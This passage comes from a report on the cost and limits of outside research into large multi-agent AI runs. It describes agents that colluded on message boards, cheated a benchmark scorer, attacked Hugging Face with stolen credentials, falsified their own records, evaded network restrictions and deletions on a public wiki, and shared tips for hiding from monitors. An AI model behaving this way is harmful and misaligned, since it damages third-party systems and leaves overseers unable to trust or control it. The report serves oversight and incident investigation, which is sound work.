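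The run can't supply the missing evidence because OpenAI changed too much during it. OpenAI replaced the model, added agents, gave them the Euler solution and passed ideas between groups, and any of these changes could have made the difference. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, whose choices were also part of the method.

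A proper comparison would keep the model, prompts and human help the same and vary only the number of agents, with several runs at each number.

This comparison is harder now that the proof is public. An agent with access to the current web could look up the answer, and future models may learn it in training. OpenAI could still rerun the test with its September model and copy of the web, if it kept both. Everyone else would need to choose a different unsolved problem, which might be too hard for any number of agents.

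### What larger groups add

Smaller experiments give better evidence on group size. Anthropic tested groups of different sizes for the system card of Claude Opus 5.5, the safety and capability report that accompanied the model. According to Understanding AI, going from one agent to 10 brought the largest improvement, and gains beyond that were much smaller. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time, so on those tasks the extra agents mainly made the work faster.

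An outsider could afford a similar experiment. Opus 5.5 is commercially available, and running groups of 1, 10, 30 and 100 agents for two hours each takes 282 agent-hours, or just under 12 agent-days. At the OpenClaw rates, that would cost about $1,200 to $2,400, or $24,000 to $47,000 for 20 repetitions. Running 10 agents for 20 hours takes the same 200 agent-hours as running 100 agents for two hours. The researcher would also need suitable tasks and a scaffold that lets 100 agents exchange messages, and differences in either could change the result.

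However, a paper released on 17 September by researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, found some advantages to using teams of agents. According to Understanding AI, the paper compared several arrangements of collaborating agents with agents working alone. The teams scored higher on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, and only a team finished one of the tasks. Teams helped most on long tasks where they could check their progress.

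If that result holds more widely, studying agents one at a time would underestimate what groups can do, but one task is weak evidence that it does. Even if a single agent fails all five attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 45%. Outsiders could test the claim on public models, but a single agent would need more than eight days to match the working hours of 100 agents running for two hours. Each repetition would take another eight days unless the researchers ran several at once.

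#### Ord's estimate

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, has tried to express the returns to group size as a single number. He borrows a parameter, λ (lambda), from economists who study how much faster a project goes when more people join it. In the standard form,

speed-up = N^λ

where N is the number of workers. If λ is 1, ten agents finish in a tenth of the time. If λ is 0, they take as long as one. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter, because people who work side by side duplicate effort and get in each other's way. Understanding AI reports that Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, close to economists' estimates for human teams.

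The formula also gives the total work a project takes. N agents finish a project N^λ times faster than one agent would, so together they use N^(1 − λ) times as many agent-hours.

| Agents | Speed-up if λ = 0.5 | Speed-up if λ = 0.7 | Total agent-hours if λ = 0.5 | Total agent-hours if λ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 5 times | 3.2 times | 2 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 25 times | 10 times | 4 times |
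| 1,000 | 32 times | 126 times | 32 times | 8 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 631 times | 100 times | 16 times |

If these values applied to the Navier–Stokes run, 1,000 agents would have needed 12 to 18 days instead of 88 hours, but only a third to a half of the agent-hours. By using 10,000 agents, OpenAI would have paid two to three times as much to get its proof a week or two sooner. If the original run cost $19.5 million, the middle estimate, a run with 1,000 agents would cost about $6 million to $10 million. Brown's remark that the comparison was too expensive is plausible at that price.

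This calculation extrapolates a long way from Ord's estimate. It applies the estimate to a different model, and λ could change as the group grows or as companies get better at training agents to collaborate. The formula also assumes that a single agent would eventually finish, so it can't describe the task in the Microsoft and Berkeley paper that only a team completed.

Outsiders could estimate λ by timing groups of different sizes on the same task. If one agent takes 20 hours and ten take five, the speed-up is 4 and λ is log 4 / log 10, or about 0.6. If a task takes one agent four days and λ is 0.6, ten agents would finish in about a day and 100 in about six hours. Running all three group sizes once would use 39 agent-days and cost roughly $4,000 to $8,000. Ten repetitions would cost $39,000 to $79,000, or about one to two times the cost of HAL.

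A group of 1,000 agents would finish the same task in an hour and a half, for $6,000 to $13,000. Large groups become very expensive when they run for days, but a researcher with a modest grant could afford to study a thousand agents briefly. The researcher would probably hit rate limits before running out of money.

### Why such runs happen inside companies

An AI company that runs its own model pays for chips, electricity and staff rather than the list price, and it gives up whatever it could have earned by serving customers with the same machines. If it has spare machines, an extra experiment may cost it little. An outsider's bill also includes any profit the company makes on the sale.

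A company can also exceed the rate limits it sets for others. The Navier–Stokes run produced about 25 million output tokens a minute, so output alone would have used more than half of the highest listed limit for Astra. If cached input counts fully toward that limit, a customer would need about 25 days to process the number of tokens in the first row of the cost table, and more than seven months for the second row. A customer could negotiate a higher limit, but the company would again have to agree.

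No customer could have bought access to the model OpenAI used, because it was still in training. Its weights changed partway through the run. Waiting for the public release would only partly help, since the released version may behave differently from the versions that worked on the proof.

OpenAI had also trained its models to work together. Earlier reasoning models had been trained to reason alone, and Brown said that messages from other agents distracted them. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to pursue goals together. Latent Space quotes Ethan Knight, whom it lists among OpenAI-affiliated posters, as saying that the company spent "the past year" on this kind of training. A university can put a thousand copies of an open-weight model on a message board, but if that model was never trained to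 collaborate, the experiment may reveal little about OpenAI's agents.

How quickly a group can decide also matters. OpenAI heard the rumours on 1 September, started the agents that day and had a proof on 5 September. An academic group would first have to persuade a funder to provide several million dollars, whereas OpenAI covered the OpenClaw bill.

If the Navier–Stokes run cost $2.6 million, the lowest estimate, OpenAI spent as much in less than four days as 65 HALs or 26 HELMs would have cost. At $7.8 million, it spent as much as 195 HALs would have cost. HAL and HELM were individual projects, and a university can spend far more than one of its research groups. But few universities would spend millions of dollars to observe one group of agents once.

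Around 2020, academics were already writing about a "compute divide" between companies that could afford to train the largest models and universities that couldn't. Universities could still study many of those models once they were available, because asking a model a question cost very little. A many-agent run can cost millions, so the divide now also affects people who only want to observe how finished models behave.

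Companies also choose which questions to spend money on. OpenAI had an obvious reason to pay for a proof that would make headlines, but much less reason to pay several million dollars more to learn whether a smaller group of agents would have found it. A safety researcher would have more use for that comparison, which would show what changes as groups grow, than for a second proof of the same theorem.

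### Questions that stay affordable

Outsiders can probably do without 10,000 agents for most purposes. Anthropic's results suggest that 10 agents achieve most of what 100 can. If so, researchers can study much of what groups can do for a few thousand dollars a run. Ord's estimate supports a similar conclusion, since smaller groups use fewer agent-hours to finish the same work.

OpenAI's own Euler result is an example. It used about 100 agents for 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours, which is less than 1% of the Navier–Stokes total. If the agents wrote tokens at the same pace as in the Navier–Stokes run, the Euler run would cost about $45,000 to $110,000 at Astra prices, based on the first two rows of the cost table. A well-funded university group could pay that, but it couldn't have bought the model.

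Some mathematical results have been cheaper still. In July OpenAI used an internal version of Astra to find solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade. It claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each at GPT-5.6 Sol prices, which would be less than $5,000 at Astra's. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it solved one in ten, each solution really cost closer to $20,000. The same post mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 in tokens on a search for cryptographic weaknesses.

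People can also replace some of the agents. The mathematicians Alpöge and Buckmaster solved a version of the Euler problem, with an outside force acting on the fluid, after almost a year of work that relied heavily on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that on 20 November the two announced a solution to Navier–Stokes stronger than the one OpenAI produced with 10,000 agents. They are not a clean example of independent research, because Alpöge works for Anthropic.

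All this evidence is about how well groups perform, and the argument is weaker for safety. Ten agents may solve nearly as many problems as 1,000, but studying them may not show what 1,000 would do to each other or to computers outside the experiment. A larger group has more chances to produce a rare bad idea, and once one agent posts it, many more can pick it up. Researchers can find out whether that happens only by running the large group or getting access to the records of a company that did.

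## What it cost outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face attack

Between 29 July and 16 August 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises to study records of an attack that a large group of its agents had made on Hugging Face earlier in July. Their analysis used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI gave them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what the agents did and are unusually open about what the data couldn't settle.

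### The attack and the investigators

The attack grew out of a test that OpenAI began on 7 July, running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on what the investigators call a message board. Much of this traffic was about ways to cheat the benchmark's automatic scorer. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

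Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype not intended for release. The investigators use OpenAI's name for it, "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM. Almost all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety research group Redwood Research, spent six days on site over three visits. Their analysis covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's security or safeguards. It was 91 pages long, and OpenAI's own post-mortem, published the same day, was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings of its internal inquiry.

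### What the $400,000 paid for

The $400,000 comes to about $67,000 a day over six days, or $22,000 per investigator per day, and about $300 per transcript. It doesn't include the investigators' pay, since METR's policy is to accept free credits for such work but no fee. It also doesn't include the time of the nine OpenAI researchers who answered questions.

The investigators used the credits to read the records OpenAI supplied, which included about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most of the entries were fragments of files that agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The investigators sorted the entries into about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages.

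The transcripts were the larger job. Many ran to millions of tokens, though OpenAI redacted some of the exact figures. If the average was 5 million, the whole set would hold 6.5 billion tokens, and reading it once at $4 per million, the input price of Opus 5.5, would cost $26,000. The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set, each using GPT-5.6 Sol to look for a particular kind of behaviour, such as an attempt to warn a human. At the same price, twelve readings would cost $312,000, so an investigation of this size could plausibly use up $400,000. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours for one such transcript and more than 150 working years for all of them.

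Speed mattered as much as price. The investigators started with a rate limit of 40 million tokens a minute, the same as the highest tier OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra. At their request, OpenAI raised it to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. Reading 6.5 billion tokens twelve times would take more than 32 hours at the first rate and a little over three at the last. The third visit lasted two days, so at the original limit these readings alone would have filled most of it.

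Money alone wouldn't have been enough for this analysis, because Sol's safety filters for hacking got in the way at first and OpenAI had to switch them off. An outsider with the transcripts and $400,000, but only an ordinary customer account, might have got stuck there.

Running the event again would be a separate and larger expense. At the rates estimated from the OpenClaw bill, $100 to $200 per agent-day, running 20,000 agents for one day would cost $2 million to $4 million. The actual cost would depend on how long the agents ran and what HPIM would cost if OpenAI sold it. Somebody would also have to build a stand-in for Hugging Face so that the agents didn't attack the real one. A cheaper experiment would connect 1,200 agents from the start and run them for two days, for $240,000 to $480,000. It would show what agents do once they can talk to each other, but not how often isolated agents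 find a way to communicate.

However detailed the record is, it is still one observation of a group, because the agents could see what the others were doing. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### How more data changed the findings

The original plan was a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 board entries. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, but the entries arrived late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back.

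On the second visit, the outside investigators estimated when each action had taken place and began matching messages to the agents that had written them. They drew 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack. Only three of those 15 came from agents whose transcripts were among the 285 they had. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The company had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in, which would tend to leave out agents that had helped in other ways.

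After the second draft reported this gap, OpenAI invited the investigators a third time and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time the set included every HPIM or Sol transcript from the ExploitGym runs of 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author. The best estimate is therefore that the set includes transcripts from the agents that wrote 99% of the messages, with a lower 95% confidence bound of about 95%. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the investigators estimated that they had covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

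After their second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. With the extra transcripts, which covered nearly all the agent authors, they could reconstruct joint projects that had involved dozens or hundreds of agents. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of these projects, usually referred to an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments.

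The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious tests. If they had stopped after two visits, they would probably have treated those records as intact.

The investigation also corrected the public account of why the agents attacked. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to know how the scorer worked, because they wrongly expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers days before the attack. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had reported, based on OpenAI's own statement, that they broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions. Guarding those solutions more closely wouldn't have removed the agents' main reason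 to attack.

From its own forensic analysis, Hugging Face could establish that the attack had happened and when, but outsiders needed OpenAI's records to learn what the agents were trying to do. The Decoder says the analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Some messages between agents have turned up on a public website, but the message board in this case was inside OpenAI's systems.

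### Reading the evidence with a model that took part

The three investigators gave most of the reading to analysis agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed further agents of their own. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and more credits would have produced more pages for the same three people to read. The investigators read many messages and selected transcript passages themselves, but they say that in practice they had to defer substantially to the analysis agents. They did not have time to make much use of three of the twelve sweeps, including the two on joint projects and team structure, which a researcher studying group behaviour would probably want most.

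The analysis agents made mistakes that took some time to catch. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for agents that thought of warning a human returned ten cases, but only three to six were real, and none of those agents warned anyone. The search for falsified records missed several known cases.

Results also depended on the definition a sweep used. Under a strict definition, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their records. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

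To measure how much a sweep overlooks, a person has to read a random sample of passages without the model's help and count what the sweep missed. In records this long, a rare behaviour might not appear in any sample that a person has time to read.

Sol was also too lenient towards the agents it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, and the analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

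This leniency is more worrying because about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on Sol, and they had cooperated in work that they recognised as unwanted and outside their task. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception in Sol's analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have detected it. They also worried that reading about agents colluding could make the analysis agents more likely to collude.

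A second reading by another company's model would be a sensible check. On the assumptions above, one sweep with Opus 5.5 would cost about $26,000, so price wouldn't prevent it. However, OpenAI would have to let a competitor's model process the raw reasoning of an unreleased system. It is protective of that reasoning and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts in the published report. Running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines would avoid this problem, though the model might analyze the reasoning less well.

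Some of the findings depend much less on Sol's judgement. For example, a person can check whether a message appears in an agent's transcript. The investigators tested their estimated times against about 139,000 known ones and found a median error of 12 seconds, with 99.8% of estimates within five minutes. The test favoured stretches of transcript with many known times, and one estimate was about nine hours off. Even so, the report is more reliable about which agent posted what, and when, than about why agents acted as they did or how often they meant to deceive.

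### What the investigators could not test

On 28 July, the day before the two sides reached their agreement, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log cases in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions. It also wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst cases. The researchers would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The most thorough inquiries would also include ablation tests, in which researchers remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

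The investigators got interviews at OpenAI and eventually nearly complete transcripts, but they couldn't run HPIM. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

A transcript of what an agent did in one situation can't show what the same model would have done in another. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating suspicious behaviour in models, argues that a bad action alone doesn't prove that a model is misaligned (that it has aims its developers didn't intend). The essay says that researchers who have looked into alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

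Impossible tasks may partly explain why agents cheated in the Hugging Face incident, though they wouldn't excuse an attack on another company. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40% of the benchmark's target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, and Wijk and colleagues think that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. A researcher with access to HPIM could give it only solvable tasks and see whether it still cheated. Outsiders can try this with Sol, but Sol is only a proxy for the model that did most of the work.

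The agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they collaborated. OpenAI requested the seventh, which was whether the benchmark had contributed.

The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed each other's requests. The remark fits Understanding AI's account of how OpenAI trains some of its models, but the investigators couldn't pursue it.

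They also couldn't ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. There was reason to ask about a pattern, because OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and kept compromising OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, when the period under investigation ended. METR had also published a report in May on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against users' intentions, based on access to models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

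The table sorts the questions that remained open by the main thing that stood in the way.

| Open question | Main obstacle | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would HPIM do this again, or behave differently with other tasks? | Access | OpenAI had shut the model down |
| Was the attack part of a wider pattern, and would the agents have gone further? | Access | OpenAI's terms excluded both questions, and the second also requires running HPIM |
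| What in training caused the behaviour? | Access, then time | The terms excluded it, and the work could take months |
| How did the agents' teams work in detail? | Time | The investigators couldn't read much of the analysis they had commissioned |
| Did Sol describe the agents fairly? | Method | People can't read enough of the record to check an AI analyst thoroughly |
| Did agents alter or delete evidence without leaving a trace? | Method | A successful alteration might not show in the transcript |
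| How often would a group like this form? | Money, then access | An answer needs repeated runs, probably at millions of dollars each, and the original model |

Money was the main obstacle to answering only one of these questions, partly because OpenAI paid for the reading. An outsider without free credits would have paid ten times HAL's bill.

More money would also have eased the shortage of time, since a larger team could have read more of the analysis, but OpenAI decided how many days the investigators had on site. Spending more now wouldn't help determine whether agents altered the evidence. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had obtained administrator rights that could have let them edit it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed the board in any way that matters. To be certain, they would have needed a second copy that the agents couldn't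 reach, and OpenAI would have had to set that up before the incident.

### OpenAI's terms and the investigators' defence

Critics objected that OpenAI had too much control over an investigation of itself. It set the dates, agreed the list of questions and could redact any non-public information beyond a general description of the terms. It also decides whether to invite the same people next time. Some said a report written on such terms can't be called independent, and that OpenAI was getting credit for openness without much risk. OODA Loop's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* points readers to an opinion piece that calls the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

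The news site Common Dreams reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI cited METR's findings when they called for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies. If such an agency had the power to demand records, it could investigate a company without being invited.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They say these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and the negotiation of redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. They say OpenAI was very forthcoming, and that bringing in outsiders during its own inquiry set "an excellent precedent".

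The outside investigators also had a safeguard against censorship. The report opens with a statement that, except where the text says otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Under the agreement, this statement had to include a notice if OpenAI removed something important and the two sides couldn't agree on how to describe it. This makes it hard for OpenAI to remove a major finding secretly, but it doesn't prevent OpenAI from softening the tone, and it doesn't cover questions that the terms ruled out from the start.

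Readers can't check the result as they could with HAL's published transcripts. The private version of the report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, while the public one is limited to thirty verbatim excerpts and some paraphrases. Outsiders mostly have to trust an account of 1,300 transcripts by three people who had to rely on Sol for much of it.

The critics are right that the scope left out the questions that matter most for predicting what such agents will do next. There is less evidence that OpenAI steered the answers to the questions it did allow. It twice responded to criticism of its data by handing over more, and the last batch revealed the falsified records, which did not make the incident look better. But it could have refused each time. On 3 August the investigators proposed a fuller dataset, and OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because assembling the data would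 take too long. Eleven days later it agreed to provide most of the data they requested in a revised proposal. If it hadn't changed its mind, they would have had to publish with data on about 30% of the activity related to the attack.

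## Messages between agents found on a public wiki

On 4 September 2026, four researchers published a report on a website called collusion.wiki, along with about 18,000 posts by AI agents that had used public websites to swap answers. This was nine days after OpenAI and its outside investigators reported on the Hugging Face attack. The researchers had not run the agents, and they had received no data from OpenAI, whose name many of the agents used.

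### How the record survived

Most of the posts were on DSEwiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. It is 25 years old and had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents' task was to look up facts on the web under time pressure. They were supposed to read the web without writing to it, but they found a way to post and first did so on DSEwiki on 24 May. A moderator deleted their pages on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, then stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July.

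DSEwiki saves every edit longer than 64 characters, even if someone later deletes the page. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen used this edit history to rebuild all but a few of the deleted pages. Von Arx belongs to the Nightingale Collective, a nonprofit group that studies AI safety. The researchers removed personal information and all ordinary human traffic except the moderators' deletions, then published the rest as a download and in an online explorer.

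Asking a model a question costs almost nothing, and Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that researchers found the agents' message boards partly by asking GPT-5.6 Sol where it would look for one if it went rogue.

### Who ran the agents

The agents used more than 3,700 different names, including "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". Such names are weak evidence of a link to OpenAI, because anyone can type "OpenAI" into a wiki. The number of names isn't a reliable count of agents either, since one agent could use several names and several agents could share one.

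Network addresses are harder to fake. About 98.5% of the roughly 17,000 agent edits on DSEwiki came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses to train and run its models. Many other companies also rent machines there, but within minutes of an edit from Azure, the same page usually received a read request from an address that OpenAI lists for ChatGPT's page-fetching tool. The researchers counted 380,901 requests from those addresses in June alone. This connects the edits to OpenAI's models, though an OpenAI customer could have been running the models.

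Starting on 21 June, visitors whose browsing looked human came to the agents' pages from 13 IP addresses registered to "OpenAI OpCo, LLC". The agents had posted on 26 of the previous 30 days, and they stopped the day after the first visit. Given this timing, OpenAI very probably knew about the activity and ended it. The agents may still have belonged to a customer, since OpenAI could have stopped them by closing the customer's account.

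Two further arguments suggest that an OpenAI customer did not run the agents. The agents tried attacks on the wiki, and OpenAI's safeguards for outside users would probably have blocked at least one of them. The researchers also treated cost as evidence, arguing that running so many agents over six weeks would be "unusual and expensive" for anyone outside an AI company.

### Was it too expensive for an outsider?

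The researchers did not estimate the cost, but the agents' schedule allows a rough estimate. In one example, an agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question, waited 43.5 minutes, and then had about a minute to answer a follow-up. A typical task had five questions, so it would have lasted a little over an hour with a single wait, or a little over three hours with a wait before every follow-up. The table uses the $100 to $200 per agent-day estimated from the OpenClaw bill, except in the first row, which uses the average price of an attempt in HAL.

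| Assumption about the 3,700 names | Agent-days | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each made one attempt at HAL's average price | – | about $7,000 |
| Each was one agent working for about an hour | 160 | $16,000 to $33,000 |
| Each was one agent working for just over three hours | 500 | $50,000 to $100,000 |
| Each was one agent working without a break for six weeks | 155,000 | $16 million to $31 million |

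The last row is implausible for agents on short, timed tasks. A well-funded university group could afford any of the others, and HAL's team paid for nearly six times as many attempts. The actual cost could be much higher, because agents that did the task without posting left no names. If only one agent in ten posted, the costs in the second and third rows would range from $160,000 to $1 million. Most academics could not afford that, though a large company testing its own product could.

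The unusual tasks are better evidence of OpenAI's involvement than the cost of running the agents. An outsider would have needed a reason to give thousands of agents the same timed questions, and the researchers couldn't find the tasks in any public test. Cost will also become weaker evidence as prices fall. The addresses and the safeguards were also stronger evidence than the cost.

On the day the findings were published, an OpenAI spokesperson would not say whether the agents belonged to the company and noted that it hadn't had a chance to review the findings, according to TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026). A day later, OpenAI confirmed the main conclusion in a statement about what it called the "wiki incident", "where our agents wrote to several internet sites". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints the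 statement in full. The statement doesn't give the number of agents, the purpose of their task or the date staff found out.

### The argument over disclosure

OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it considered it similar to cases of misalignment it had already described. Reuters reported that the company's leadership had known for weeks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, explains that the EU code of practice OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm. A wiki of agents' notes doesn't clearly fit either category. On 16 September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

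Mowshowitz calls the silence a cover-up. He points out that METR's Hugging Face investigation covered the period from 26 June, four days after the agents left the wiki, so the wiki was outside its scope.

Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki activity, but nobody can test this. OpenAI's employees had apparently seen the wiki more than two weeks before the attack, so disclosure would have prevented it only if public pressure had led OpenAI to take precautions that it didn't take on its own.

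### What the posts show about cooperation

The agents cooperated by asking one another for answers, pooling results and trying to learn the next questions in advance. Many received questions that other agents had already answered, and Mynavi News's *書き込み禁止のAIが外部Wikiに1万8000回投稿、人間が削除しても止まらず* (2026) reports that the later agents could answer these immediately. When one agent posted a way around a network restriction, another replied 14 minutes later that it had worked.

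The agents also tried to keep their shared notes from being deleted. On 19 June, one of them noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup whose name began with ZZZ, so that it would last longer. More backups followed. Mynavi News says the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. This is the closest the record comes to an experiment, because a person intervened and the agents' response is dated. One agent's notice mentioned the deletions, so there is little doubt that they prompted the backups.

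The agents' gains are harder to measure because the wiki doesn't contain their scores, so outsiders can't compare agents that copied answers with agents that worked alone. The 18,000 posts come to about five per name, while the agents in the Hugging Face case exchanged nearly 60 messages and files each. The actual difference may be smaller, because the wiki may not have kept very short replies.

The agents' reasoning is also missing, and without it readers disagree about the agents' motives. Fortune (2026) describes posts with tips for hiding from human monitors, while Mynavi News's summary says the posts showed no malice or intent to conceal. NDTV's *Thousands Of AI Agents. One Wiki* reports a dispute over whether the agents were hacking. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, said they had "crossed a line", and OpenAI disagreed. In the Hugging Face case, investigators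 could at least read what an agent had written to itself before it acted.

The researchers didn't know whether the task was part of training or a test. If copied answers earned higher scores in a test, they spoiled the measurement. In training, those higher scores could also have taught the model to look for other agents' answers next time.

The posts also cannot show how typical the behaviour was, because only OpenAI knows how many agents had the task. If 3,700 agents posted, that would be 74% of a group of 5,000 but less than 1% of a group of 500,000. Even the correct percentage would describe only one group of agents.

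### Public traces as a research method

If the public posts average 500 tokens, the whole collection holds 9 million tokens, and Claude Opus 5.5 could read it for about $36, compared with about $26,000 for the Hugging Face transcripts. The study mainly required people's time, including that of five helpers whom the researchers thank for analysis, translation and advice.

The agents also created work for site owners. DSEwiki's moderator took about five weeks to finish repairing the damage. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its own systems after other organisations reported intrusions. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI без разрешения правили вики фонда Wikimedia* reports that the foundation found unauthorised edits by OpenAI's agents and millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Almost all the edits were in test areas that ordinary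 readers don't see.

Because the data was public, others could build on it immediately. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding new sites where agents had gathered. The most useful follow-up came from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined tens of thousands of records from a service that scans web addresses for security threats. Thousands of requests targeted many of the same data sources as the wiki agents, and this traffic collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity. These records independently supported the original account and showed that such behaviour had begun by 6 March, about two months earlier than the wiki suggested.

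Other traces are harder to attribute. In a second study, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), Cable, Chiu and colleagues added records from a Portuguese web archive and found a failed attack on a US Department of Education site. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Transluce did "not confidently attribute" the attempt to OpenAI, although the tactics were consistent with earlier activity by OpenAI's agents. The information the agents were looking for seemed to match a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark. Anyone can run a public benchmark, so the argument that helped identify OpenAI on the wiki doesn't apply here.

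The cases listed in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* show the same problem more clearly. In October, volunteers linked attempts to get past website restrictions to benchmark runs of MiniMax, GLM and Grok models, none of which OpenAI makes. In other cases, they couldn't identify the model or who was running it. The wiki agents were unusually easy to trace because so many had put OpenAI's name on their posts.

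Nobody outside OpenAI knows why posting surged on 16 June. The company may have started more agents, changed the model or altered the task, or one agent's idea may have spread. Traces have no control condition, so a researcher would have to run groups of agents with and without each change to tell these explanations apart.

Searching public wikis also detects only groups of agents that escape containment, so it could not have found the internal message board in the Hugging Face case. A company with tighter controls will leave fewer traces even if its agents cooperate just as much, so the number of public incidents is a poor way to compare companies. If OpenAI closes the gaps its agents used, outsiders will lose this source of evidence.

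There is probably more to find. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that bypassed security controls or otherwise affected their systems, and that its review will take months. Some of those organisations may hold server logs that could fill gaps in the public record, but independent researchers will need permission to read them.

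## Many-agent experiments run outside the AI companies

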